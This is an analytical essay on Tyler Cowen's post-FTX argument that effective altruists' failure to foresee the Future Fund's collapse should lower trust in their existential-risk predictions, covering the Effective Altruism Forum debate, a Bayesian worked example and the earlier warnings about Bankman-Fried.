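# Tyler Cowen's argument from the FTX collapse against effective altruists' judgment on existential risk

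## The FTX collapse and what Cowen wrote about it

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. In November 2022, days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, he argued there in five sentences that the people around the FTX Future Fund had not foreseen the end of their own fund, and that their predictions of risks to humanity therefore deserved less trust. Effective altruists and writers close to them disputed the argument, and people have since raised it again in disputes over artificial intelligence, which Cowen's post did not mention.

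### Effective altruism and the Future Fund

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. One of its best-known ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a high-paying job to donate the earnings. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the most famous person to have done this. A month before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) reported that he had built the company to give away 99 per cent of his wealth, and that he planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

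Part of the movement holds to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future, because so many future lives are at stake. In a July 2022 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the movement, told Cowen that a very good fertility programme might add a billion people to the world, while extinction would prevent trillions upon trillions of future lives. If that is right, even a small cut in the chance of extinction outweighs most other good works. The dangers longtermists usually have in mind include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes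 an existential catastrophe.

The Future Fund, which started in early 2022, made grants on longtermist grounds with money from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. Within months it had committed about $160 million. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, introduced Bankman-Fried on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and longtermist projects. Part of the fund's staff's job was to predict which existential risks were serious and which grants might reduce them.

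### The collapse

FTX's troubles began at Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX issued. On 6 November Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Young, NunoSempere and colleagues (2022) recorded in *FTX Crisis. What we know and some forecasts* that on 8 November Bankman-Fried announced a sale of the main exchange to Binance, which backed out a day later. He then looked for some $8 billion elsewhere. *Sadly FTX*, a chronicle of the affair on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that when this failed he put FTX and Alameda into Chapter 11, the American procedure for bankruptcy under court supervision, and the man who had led Enron out of bankruptcy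 took charge. The firms filed on 11 November.

The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill wrote that they were "shocked and immensely saddened", that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

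Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, and the Bahamas extradited him to the United States later that month, according to Fortune (2024). A New York jury convicted him on 2 November 2023. The next day, the New Statesman reissued McBain's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (2023) and asked whether effective altruism would survive his conviction. On 28 March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that he stole over $8 billion from customers in a scheme that ran from 2019 to 2022. They said he had FTX's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw practically without limit, and had false financial statements prepared for Alameda's lenders. He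 lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

### Two interviews and a bet

Cowen knew the people he was writing about. He interviewed both Bankman-Fried and MacAskill in 2022 on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, and many applicants to his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, come from EA circles.

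*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded on 6 January, opens with Cowen calling his guest "perhaps, the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away". Later, Cowen remarked that most institutions contain hidden leverage (borrowing not labelled as such), and that "you don't understand the institution until you understand where's the implicit leverage". He was asking about decentralised finance, the lending and trading that runs on blockchains without a central firm. Bankman-Fried answered with the unreported swaps between banks before the 2008 crisis and with private loans in crypto. Neither man turned to FTX, where, going by the prosecutors' dates, the fraud was then in about its third year.

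After the collapse, readers went back to a passage about ethics. Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the average outcome and not about the spread. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth comes into being and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

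If the present world has a value of 1, a single round is worth 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 on average, so a risk-neutral player accepts it, and accepts every later round for the same reason. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ, which grows without limit, while the chance that anything still exists is 0.51ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. Ten rounds offer a chance of about one in 840 of having 1,024 Earths. Cowen asked whether continuing to play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St. Petersburg paradox is an old puzzle about a gamble that has an infinite expected value but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so, and might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". His one substantial reservation was that a second Earth might add less value than the first if humanity would have settled it anyway.

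Cowen put the same bet to MacAskill on 7 July and told him that Bankman-Fried had said yes. Bankman-Fried was not that blunt in the January transcript, though a yes follows from what he did say. Cowen's own view was "no way should you do it". MacAskill did not want the bet either, because he intuitively gave less and less weight to each further gain, but he thought a refusal was hard to defend in theory and said he would at least need better odds. Cowen offered him 90 to 10, played 200 times, which gives a chance of survival below one in a billion.

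The bet concerns a risk that the player sees and accepts. In November, Cowen instead complained that the people around the fund had not seen the risk at all, and he did not refer to the bet.

### "A simple point about existential risk"

Cowen's post appears in the archive of Marginal Revolution (2022) between the link round-ups of Sunday 13 and Monday 14 November, two or three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), he begins by observing that hardly anyone around the fund "saw the existential risk to…Future Fund", although they were "as close to it as one could possibly be". The ellipsis is Cowen's and sets up a joke in which he uses a term for the end of humanity to describe the end of a grantmaker. Critics soon accused him of using the term in two senses.

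In the second sentence, Cowen wrote that he was "thus" sceptical of these people's ability to predict existential risk more generally, in systems "far more complex and also far more distant". He then wrote that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty and imperfections", adding in brackets that the humanities remain underrated. He preferred investing in talent and good institutions to trying to "fine-tune predictions". He ended by hoping that EA, if it was going to learn lessons, would not neglect this one.

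Set out in steps, with the two that he left unstated marked as such, the argument runs:

1. The people around the Future Fund were as close to it as anyone could be.
2. Hardly any of them foresaw its end.
3. (Unstated) People who miss a danger at close range are less likely to be good at seeing dangers that are harder to observe.
4. Existential risks arise in systems far more complex and more distant than the fund.
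5. Therefore their predictions of existential risk deserve less trust.
6. Many of the real sources of existential risk are hubris, frailty and other human failings.
7. (Unstated) Talent and good institutions protect against such failings better than finer predictions do.
8. Therefore it is generally better to invest in talent and good institutions than in finer predictions.

Cowen inferred step 5 from step 2, and the inference depends almost entirely on step 3. He reasoned from an easier case to a harder one, which works if both tasks draw on the same ability. If foresight is largely a matter of good judgment across many subjects, a failure in one subject is a reason to doubt someone's judgment in others. But if it is mostly domain-specific, a biologist's misjgudment of a crypto exchange does little to discredit their estimate of pandemic risk.

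The sixth step may be meant to address this worry. Taken alone, it supports only the preference for institutions, but it also links the two kinds of failure. If hubris brought down FTX and also threatens humanity, then the fund's people missed a small example of what they were supposed to be looking for. Cowen did not state this link explicitly, and he gave no examples of existential risks that arise from hubris.

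The first two steps are weaker than they look. "Hardly anyone" allows for exceptions, and some former Alameda employees had objected to Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. The fund's staff were close to the fund itself, but it was destroyed by a shortfall in FTX's accounts that Bankman-Fried was hiding.

Cowen's conclusion was also more modest than some later uses of it. He wrote that he was "skeptical" but gave no figure for how far trust should fall. He also did not write that existential risk is small. Forecasters with poor judgment may underestimate a danger as easily as overestimate it, and Cowen, who wanted to invest in institutions because of existential risk, evidently thought there was something to guard against.

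Two estimates of the probability of nuclear war from October 2022, weeks before the collapse, illustrate what Cowen meant by fine-tuning. Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised both in their newsletter on longtermism and existential risk. The physicist Max Tegmark multiplied a 30 per cent chance of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine by an 80 per cent chance of a conventional NATO response and a 70 per cent chance of escalation from there, to get about 17 per cent. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a global nuclear conflict at about 1.6 per cent. The two estimates did not measure exactly the same thing, but a tenfold gap between careful people supports Cowen's preference to some extent, regardless of what happened at FTX.

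The post does not mention AI. Its phrase "existential risk more generally" includes AI risk among other risks, and applying the argument to AI relies on that phrase and on what Cowen and others wrote from 2023 on.

### Two more posts in the same days

*How to process the FTX news — a test* followed on Marginal Revolution before Monday's links appeared. Cowen reproduced a reader's hostile comment as an example of how not to think. He wrote that if your first response is to condemn EA, utilitarianism, philosophy or crypto more strongly, that is "a kind of red flag for your thought processes", even if the conclusion is correct. He argued that people too easily direct their anger at a single disgraced person, especially when others are angry too, and pointed to René Girard, the theorist of scapegoating. He recommended noting the data point and spending the time on other questions, such as which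 nineteenth-century novel the story most resembles, or which parts of Bankman-Fried's worldview remain correct and will now be undervalued.

Between the round-ups of Monday 14 and Tuesday 15 November, Cowen published *What rises and falls in status through the FTX story?*, a list that readers had requested. Common-sense morality, American corporate governance, company boards and anonymous Twitter accounts rise. EA falls as "a totalizing worldview", and Cowen remarks that glorifying expected value and "scope sensitivity" (caring in proportion to the numbers at stake) "leads people violently astray". Venture capital, earning to give and "our ability to see crazes for what they are in the moment" also fall. The journalist Annie Lowrey (2022), writing in The Atlantic on 17 November, found earning to give ironic because a movement against poverty had urged its followers to get as rich as they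 could.

The first two posts are compatible. Cowen fairly calmly lowered his estimate of one ability in one group of people, which is roughly what it means to file away a data point. His line about expected value is harder to reconcile with his test. It is a sweeping judgment on a way of thinking, published within four days of the bankruptcy, and a reader whose first reaction was the same would have raised Cowen's red flag. He would presumably reply that condemnation was not his first reaction, and that he had never said such conclusions were false.

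A more serious difficulty is that venture capitalists, whose own money was at stake, also missed the end of FTX, and Cowen thought the episode reflected badly on everybody's ability to recognise a craze. How much the fund's failure to see it coming should strengthen the belief that its people are poor judges of existential risk depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that failure if they are poor judges divided by its probability if they are not. If good judges would very probably have missed it as well, the ratio is close to one, and the failure is only weak evidence about effective altruists in particular.

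Cowen can stand by all three posts if the lesson is that hardly anyone foresees events like the FTX collapse, even the people closest to them. His preference for institutions over predictions would still hold, but it would apply to everyone's predictions. To fault effective altruists in particular, he would need a further reason to think they should have done better than the investors. The only reason he gives in the post is their closeness to FTX.

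### The St Andrews talk

In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Cowen gave a talk on effective altruism (EA), hosted by Luca Stroppa and Theron Pummer at the University of St Andrews. He said EA was strongly positive on net. He had just recommended investing in talent, and he said EA attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew of, "by a considerable margin", as he could see from the applications to Emergent Ventures. He also thought traditional charity was so badly run that any serious attempt to improve on it was welcome.

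Cowen disagreed with the movement about existential risk for several reasons. He considered war, especially nuclear war, a larger danger than artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). He thought the most likely triggers were Ukraine and Taiwan, and that neither EA nor he himself had anything special to contribute on either. He argued that once war heads the list, concern about existential risk becomes ordinary concern with foreign policy, much like that of the American establishment in 1953, and is no longer the "central room" in the EA house.

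Cowen also argued that a danger that is tiny in any one year becomes likely over a long enough period. He gave no figure, but if the chance of a major nuclear war were one in a thousand each year, the probability of at least one within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Cheaper weapons would raise the risk. He therefore gave little weight to visions of trillions of beings spread across the galaxy in thirty thousand years, which reminded him of Pascal's wager, where a minute chance of an immense reward is supposed to determine how one acts.

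As an American, Cowen wanted the United States to develop AI at full speed. He said nobody has a "magic wand" that could stop development everywhere, so the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first. He had little hope for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought aligning 97 per cent of systems would be phenomenal, but the remaining 3 per cent could still reproduce and take over. He also suspected that people who worried about alignment had made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how it could do harm.

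These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Only the comparison with nuclear war bears on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and it ranks AI second without showing that the risk is low. The 97 per cent argument, if sound, makes powerful AI look more dangerous, since a few failures would be enough. It counts against relying on alignment work and fits poorly with Cowen's call for full speed, which he based on the race with China. Ranking war above AI is also a prediction about existential risk, of the kind he had advised in November against refining.

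None of this involves FTX. Cowen said he could not fully separate EA's ideas from its sociology, and a listener who agreed might well count the conduct of EA's most famous donor as evidence about the ideas. Cowen did not make that argument in his prepared remarks. He then took questions for about an hour, but the Forum page for the talk has no transcript of them.

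## The dispute over whether missing FTX says anything about existential risk

In January 2023, a month after the St Andrews talk, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They withheld their names because they feared for their careers and funding. *Doing EA Better* quoted the five sentences from Cowen's post near the beginning, and readers argued in the long comment thread over whether his inference was sound.

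### The case for blind spots

The critique was about how the movement thinks as a group. It argued that EA had tried to become wise by gathering clever people and training them out of their biases, whereas research on collective intelligence suggests that a group's make-up and norms matter more. It described the average effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties with a quantitative or philosophical degree from an elite university, and named him Sam. It argued that people so alike, who also defer to their leaders and read little from outside the movement, should be expected to miss the same things, and gave FTX as the example.

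Cowen concluded from the missed danger that effective altruists' predictions deserve less trust. The authors instead blamed the movement's composition for the miss and proposed remedies such as elected leaders and published minutes of grantmakers' meetings. They had written most of the text before FTX failed, so the collapse only confirmed what they already believed.

It is fairly weak confirmation, since a cause peculiar to EA cannot be the main explanation of a failure that FTX's investors shared. A narrower part of their case holds up better. They reported that Forum readers had heavily downvoted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and that its author eventually deleted it. Any group that treats warnings this way will hear fewer of them.

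### Two senses of "existential risk"

John Halstead, who had worked as a researcher at an EA organisation and written about climate risk, began his reply with Cowen's argument, which he called "one of the more daft points made by a serious person" about the crash. He wrote that the argument uses "existential risk" in two senses, one being a risk of human extinction or something about as bad, and the other a risk to an organisation. In his view, effective altruists had paid too little attention to the danger that FTX would fail, but they had spent vast numbers of hours studying dangers to humanity and had applied completely different standards in doing so.

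Halstead was right about the wording, but Cowen's argument does not depend on the pun. It rests on an unstated premise, which may or may not be true, that foresight about one's own funder and foresight about dangers to humanity tend to go together. Halstead thought the two were unrelated, mainly because of the hours of study, but hours are a poor measure of accuracy. *Doing EA Better* cited a 2020 review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, and summarized it as finding that every existing method of quantifying existential risk is limited or flawed and that the most popular methods are the least rigorous.

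A commenter named Devon agreed that "existential risk" had two senses but still thought Cowen had a point. Devon saw hubris in a fund that promised on its website to improve humanity's long-term prospects and was gone within months because of fraud. Devon did not blame the researchers who study existential risk or think the episode counted against their work. But Devon argued that some people in the movement were responsible for spotting threats to the movement itself, and that they had missed one very close to them.

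An opponent replied that this argument was kinder than the one Cowen had made. The opponent accepted the conclusion that EA needs better management, but said Cowen had doubted effective altruists' predictions of existential risk, which is a judgment on their research. The opponent was right about what Cowen wrote. Devon then went beyond this kinder argument and wrote that so large an error should lower any rational person's trust in what EA produces. Devon also found it suspicious that effective altruists, many of whom usually admire Cowen, called him daft when he criticised them.

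The authors gave Halstead a different answer, denying that the two risks were separate. They wrote that the overall level of existential risk presumably depends on how much research goes into reducing it, and that the crash had clearly cut that research. They thought a simple exercise, such as working backwards from a bad outcome or mapping what the movement depended on, would have exposed the danger. Halstead replied that Cowen's point, without the rhetoric, was that effective altruists had managed the risks of working with Bankman-Fried badly. Everybody already accepted that, he said, and it had no bearing on whether the movement assessed existential risk correctly.

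The authors had shown that the fund's failure could affect existential risk, but an event can affect that risk without being evidence about anyone's estimates of it. If a fire destroys a cancer laboratory, more people may die of cancer, but the laboratory's findings are no less sound. The authors' reply is stronger as a criticism of how the fund managed risk. Anyone whose plan for protecting humanity depends on a single donor has a reason, on their own principles, to check that donor.

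### Climatologists, hurricanes and flood plains

Much of the thread was about a parody by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had imagined journalists covering other subjects the way they covered EA. In his mock news item, a mass shooting leaves a leading UN climatologist in serious condition. The imagined journalist writes that the man claims to predict the Earth's temperature until 2200 but failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood, and asks why anyone should trust climatologists about some future catastrophe. Devon's opponent thought this "dead on" as an answer to Cowen.

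Devon objected that the climatologist is one man, while EA is a movement with many roles, including watching for threats to itself. Another commenter, who had at first agreed with Cowen, rewrote the example to remove this difference. In the new version, a hurricane injures a whole group of leading climatologists who had failed to predict it, a failure much closer to their subject. Even this would not lower the commenter's confidence in the climate models, so the commenter changed sides. A friend who had also agreed with Cowen thought the scientists' failure to protect themselves was serious but still trusted the models. Both allowed, however, that if hurricanes kept injuring climatologists, one should expect less work from them, because they evidently had a blind spot about their own safety.

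A commenter on the other side offered the best revision of the climate scientist analogy. In this version, the scientist's organisation builds its headquarters on a flood plain, buys no insurance and loses the building to a flood. The commenter would then trust it less about climate catastrophe, since it had mishandled its own climate risk. The commenter added that people listen to climate scientists because they know climate science, whereas EA, and the Future Fund in particular, claimed expertise in existential risk generally. People who claim that kind of expertise lose more credibility when they miss a danger close to them.

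An objector replied that effective altruists claim expertise in risks to humanity, which has almost no overlap with expertise in risks to firms. The objector also asked whether anyone would think less of a climate-risk organisation's climate work if it got into trouble because FTX had funded it. Presumably few people would, but climate science rests on measurements and tested physical models, and estimates of existential risk have much less of that support. When an estimate rests less on established knowledge, it rests more on the general judgment of the person making it, so a lapse in that judgment should count for more. Cowen's argument therefore applies more strongly to estimates of AI risk than to estimates of pandemic risk, because there have been many pandemics to learn from and no AI catastrophe.

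Whether these parodies work depends on what the fund's people missed, since a flood on a flood plain is much easier to foresee than a mass shooting is for its victims. The flood-plain commenter therefore distinguished several possible failures. If the leaders had never considered that the money might dry up, that would be very serious, because there was a good chance that billions promised by a three-year-old crypto company would never arrive. Failing to recognise the risk of shady practices would also count heavily against them, given the history of crypto. If they had weighed the dangers but set the probabilities too low, that would be a minor fault. The commenter complained that the leaders' silence, on legal advice, made it hard to know which had happened. The commenter guessed that they had seen some risk and underestimated it, and settled on a downgrade, "but not a massive one".

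### Which failures count, and for how much

One commenter tried to rank such evidence. An unknown forecaster announces that a new pandemic, "pigeon flu", is very likely next month, and the technical arguments are too hard to follow, so you look into the forecaster's past. You might find any of these:

- egregiously bad forecasts about monkeypox, covid-19, Ebola, SARS and the 2009 swine flu
- elementary mistakes in a theoretical paper on Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs on new evidence
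- a dismal ranking at the video game League of Legends

All of them are reasons for less trust, if general competence exists, but the failed pandemic forecasts matter far more than the rest. The commenter read Cowen as presenting the FTX failure as something like those forecasts, when it was closer to the mistakes in the statistics paper. It was embarrassing and a sign of poor competence, but it didn't test the ability in question, and seemed to only because of the phrase "existential risk."

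This concedes more to Cowen than Halstead did. Errors in Bayesian statistics are a stronger reason to doubt a forecaster than a bad ranking at a game. Some of Cowen's defenders claimed only that much. They compared his remark to a warning against "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a newspaper's errors on a subject one knows and then trusting it on a subject one doesn't. On that reading, his remark was about general competence. Others replied that he would then have had no reason to put it in terms of existential risk.

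A defender of Cowen proposed talking about longtermism instead of existential risk, arguing that the largest philanthropy devoted to the very long-term future had lasted less than a year and had done nothing to secure its funding. When someone suggested that the fund had perhaps been thinking about the long term rather than the short term, the defender answered that a temple meant to last a thousand years needs solid foundations. Another reader asked whether longtermists were building a temple at all. Most of their projects aim to slightly reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and a grant that does so has succeeded even if the grantmaker closes the next day.

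That answer is fair for grants the fund had already paid, but poor for those it had promised and probably could not honour. The fund's short life suggests that its staff gave little thought to how their own plans could fail, though it does not show that they misjudged pandemics or AI. People who assess existential risk also need to be in the habit of asking how their plans could fail.

### The question nobody asked

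Another reply first appeared in November 2022 as a comment on Cowen's Marginal Revolution post, and the commenter repeated it in the Forum thread. The commenter thought that forecasting whether AI will take over this century is very different from forecasting whether FTX will suddenly collapse. More importantly, in the commenter's view, effective altruists had made no forecast about FTX, rather than a bad one. If a researcher had studied the question at length and settled on a tiny probability, that would probably have been a bad forecast. But the commenter said nobody had asked the question, whereas effective altruists had thought hard about existential risks.

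*Doing EA Better* states in a footnote that its authors knew of no effective altruist who had put a probability on an FTX collapse. The two camps agree on this but disagree about whether it is an excuse. A commenter in a separate Forum discussion, *how could we have avoided this*, also traced the error to which possibilities the community had thought worth discussing, rather than to the probabilities it assigned, and found that *more* worrying. There is good reason to worry, because the fund's staff promised grants that depended on FTX's money, and so acted as though its failure was unlikely, whether or not anyone had written down a number. Deciding which dangers to assign probabilities to is also a large part of studying existential risk, since researchers have no complete list to start from.

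The November commenter partly accepted this, but suggested that a better criticism in Cowen's spirit would be that humanity faces some danger no one is considering, just as no one had considered the end of FTX. Others had already thought of that possibility. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century, the same figure he gave for engineered pandemics. The commenter asked whether Cowen thought 1 in 30 was too low, or thought people had put too little effort into such unknown risks.

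Cowen has a limited point here. Ord's entry for unforeseen risks shows that he knew his list was incomplete, but his estimate of 1 in 30 could still be wrong. A group that has just overlooked a danger to itself has some reason to raise that estimate. But doing so would also raise the estimate of total risk, so anyone who takes the FTX failure as a lesson about unlisted dangers has more reason to worry about humanity's future and to fund the search for those dangers.

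The same writer argued that the failure of FTX must have been hard to foresee. The Future Fund had run a public competition for project ideas, and anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's integrity and the stability of his businesses. As far as the writer knew, no one did. This is weak evidence, because people seeking a grant seldom propose to investigate their funder. They may have kept quiet as much out of politeness or financial interest as because the danger was hard to see.

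### Todd's middle position

In 2023, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, listed the ways the collapse had and had not changed his mind. He now thought effective altruists were less competent than he had believed and worse judges of character, probably about average. He applied this most to those who had known Bankman-Fried best, but doubted that many others would have done much better in their place.

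Todd came close to Cowen's conclusion. He reasoned that if EA's ways of thinking were unusually good, its members should have been more likely than others to spot the fraud, but Bankman-Fried deceived them about as thoroughly as he deceived professional investors, the media and the crypto world. Todd was therefore tempted to downgrade the community's judgment across the board, and to trust its positions less the further they were from conventional wisdom.

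He made no large update on core EA ideas, "though I feel pretty unsure about it", because he saw judging character and finances as different from judging which causes matter. He thought it made no sense to discount a pandemic researcher's warnings because the researcher had not noticed their partner cheating. He now preferred conventional wisdom, expert opinion and base rates (how often such things happen in general) on matters outside EA's main subjects or a person's own expertise, such as running an organisation or estimating the likelihood of fraud.

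Todd's hesitation seems better founded than his example of the cheating partner, which helps his case because pandemic researchers have a science behind them. His exemption for core EA ideas also covers areas where nobody has a comparable record. In those areas, it assumes that long study of a subject has produced good judgment about it, which Cowen disputes.

Todd and Cowen largely agree on institutions. Todd concluded that governance matters more than he had thought, that large organisations need boards that really evaluate their chief executives, and that one should be wary of plans that rely on influential people making hard decisions at a crucial moment, for instance inside AI laboratories. He accepted most of Cowen's advice but not the inference that preceded it.

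### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to see where these people part ways. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute proposed them.

Suppose you are 70 per cent confident that a group judges risk well, and then it misses a fraud at its own funder. If good judges would miss such a fraud 80 per cent of the time and poor judges 95 per cent, your confidence should become

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.66.

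The likelihood ratio in favour of poor judgment is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, and confidence hardly moves. If good judges would miss the fraud only 30 per cent of the time and poor ones 90 per cent, the ratio is 3 and confidence drops to

0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44.

Extending this to AI risk requires a link between judging risk well in general and being sound on AI risk. With a weak link, a group is sound on AI risk with probability 0.6 if it judges risk well and 0.4 if it does not. Trust in its judgment of AI risk then starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and falls to about 0.49 when confidence in its general judgment of risk drops from 70 to 44 per cent. With a strong link, where the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, trust falls from 0.59 to about 0.41.

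| | Before the collapse | If good judges usually miss the fraud (80% against 95%) | If good judges usually catch it (30% against 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the group judges risk well | 70% | 66% | 44% |
| Trust on AI risk, weak link | 54% | 53% | 49% |
| Trust on AI risk, strong link | 59% | 56% | 41% |

The example depends on the assumption that the missed fraud is relevant to AI risk only as evidence of the group's general judgment. It also concerns how far to trust the group's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, not the probability itself.

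Halstead disputes the link. He would make its two probabilities equal, so that even a bad failure over FTX would not change trust in the group on AI risk. The pigeon-flu commenter accepts only a weak link, and so can call the failure embarrassing while lowering trust by only a few points. The flood-plain commenter would make the link stronger, because EA professed expertise in risk generally, but would wait to learn what the leaders had known before choosing between the last two columns. Defenders who stress that the fund did not last a year are in effect insisting on the last column, since good judges would have secured their funding. The November commenter, who thought the danger hard to spot, belongs in the second-to-last column and also doubts the link. The same is probably true of Todd, who compared effective altruists with the investors who were also fooled.

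Most of the thread was about the link between judgment on FTX and judgment on existential risk. The probability that good judges would have missed the fraud matters just as much. If it is as high as 80 per cent, even the strong link lowers trust in the group on AI risk by less than three points.

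## What was known about FTX beforehand, and whether forecasting skill carries over

Good judges were more or less likely to miss the fraud depending on what they could have known. Some leaders of effective altruism had heard a good deal about Bankman-Fried that the public hadn't.

### The warnings from Alameda

Soon after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that doubts about Bankman-Fried went back four years. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, gives a fuller account, based on interviews with seven people and on emails and documents from the time.

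Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. They accused him in their planning document of misreporting numbers and keeping poor results from investors, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to go, and the rest of the management team left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had.

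Four people who knew of the conversations said that around that time Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the movement. TIME's sources said the concerns were played down as ordinary startup squabbles or as one side's word against the other's. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed them as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions during an independent investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond.

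None of the people who gave these warnings foresaw a fraud on that scale or pointed to a specific crime. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. The warnings were about character and bookkeeping, but FTX did collapse because of dishonesty, poor accounts and contempt for controls.

Another employee who quit Alameda in 2018 thought TIME had made the signs look clearer than they were. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* called Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive who played video games instead of talking to his staff. But Bankman-Fried had not minded the writer telling applicants to stay away, and the firm had paid the writer for shares that no signed contract guaranteed. The writer admitted one mistake, not expecting that a startup with bad accounts might grow into a large company with bad accounts, but still could not understand how FTX had passed an audit and its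 investors' checks.

This reply makes Bankman-Fried's character harder to judge but doesn't answer the complaint about the accounts. The leaders had some reason to be cautious about the people who warned them, who had left on bad terms, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old quarrels at the Centre. Still, half the firm had walked out, which was stronger evidence than one person's word.

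### Investors, journalists and forecasters

People without this inside knowledge mostly missed the danger too. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021) drew 39 forecasters between May 2021 and March 2022. Their combined probability of a default by the end of 2022 was 2 per cent. Metaculus' forecasts on comparable questions about two rival exchanges were 5 per cent for Binance (*Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets*) and 3 per cent for Coinbase (*Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets*), so the forecasters thought FTX was, if anything, the safest of the three.

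One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2 per cent chance should happen one time in fifty. The question also closed before the crypto crash of May 2022, and the forecasters might have raised their figure afterwards. But the miss suggests that careful people with public information would usually have failed to foresee the collapse.

Investors could ask FTX for information that wasn't public, but apparently did not ask for enough. One reader of the former employee's post found that nobody had hired the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls, which the law does not require of a private company. Another skimmed a lawsuit against the investors and thought they were much more likely to have checked hurriedly or sloppily than to have been complicit. Binance, by contrast, looked at the books in November 2022 and backed out of buying FTX within a day. Journalists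 did little better than investors for most of FTX's existence. Michael Lewis had spent about six months with Bankman-Fried for a book when the firm failed, though reporting by the news site CoinDesk set off the collapse.

A few effective altruists saw some risk. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, had noted a possible danger to the movement's reputation about six months before the collapse. One Forum commenter reported having put the yearly risk of a collapse that would hit FTX's investors and the Future Fund at 10 per cent. The commenter also checked old prediction logs and found a 5 per cent estimate, from March 2022, for customers losing their money. The commenter had been thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. So at least one person in the movement had put a number on FTX's failure, although these estimates became public only after the collapse.

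### Overlooking a risk, underrating it and failing to act on it

Most effective altruists seem never to have asked whether FTX was sound, which counts against the way the movement looks for dangers. One Forum user objected that this is hindsight, and asked what else would need a full-time investigator if a 1 per cent chance of failure justifies one, and who would leave their present job to do it. But few dangers had stakes this high. Bankman-Fried had planned to give away up to $1 billion in 2022, and even a 2 per cent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $20 million. Another Forum user thought spending $10 million to investigate such risks would have been worthwhile even if it had caught only this case. However, an investigator without access to the accounts might have found nothing.

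People could see that FTX's money might stop without suspecting fraud, because the crypto lenders Celsius and Voyager had gone bankrupt in the summer of 2022. A grantmaker funded only by FTX could have planned for losing that money.

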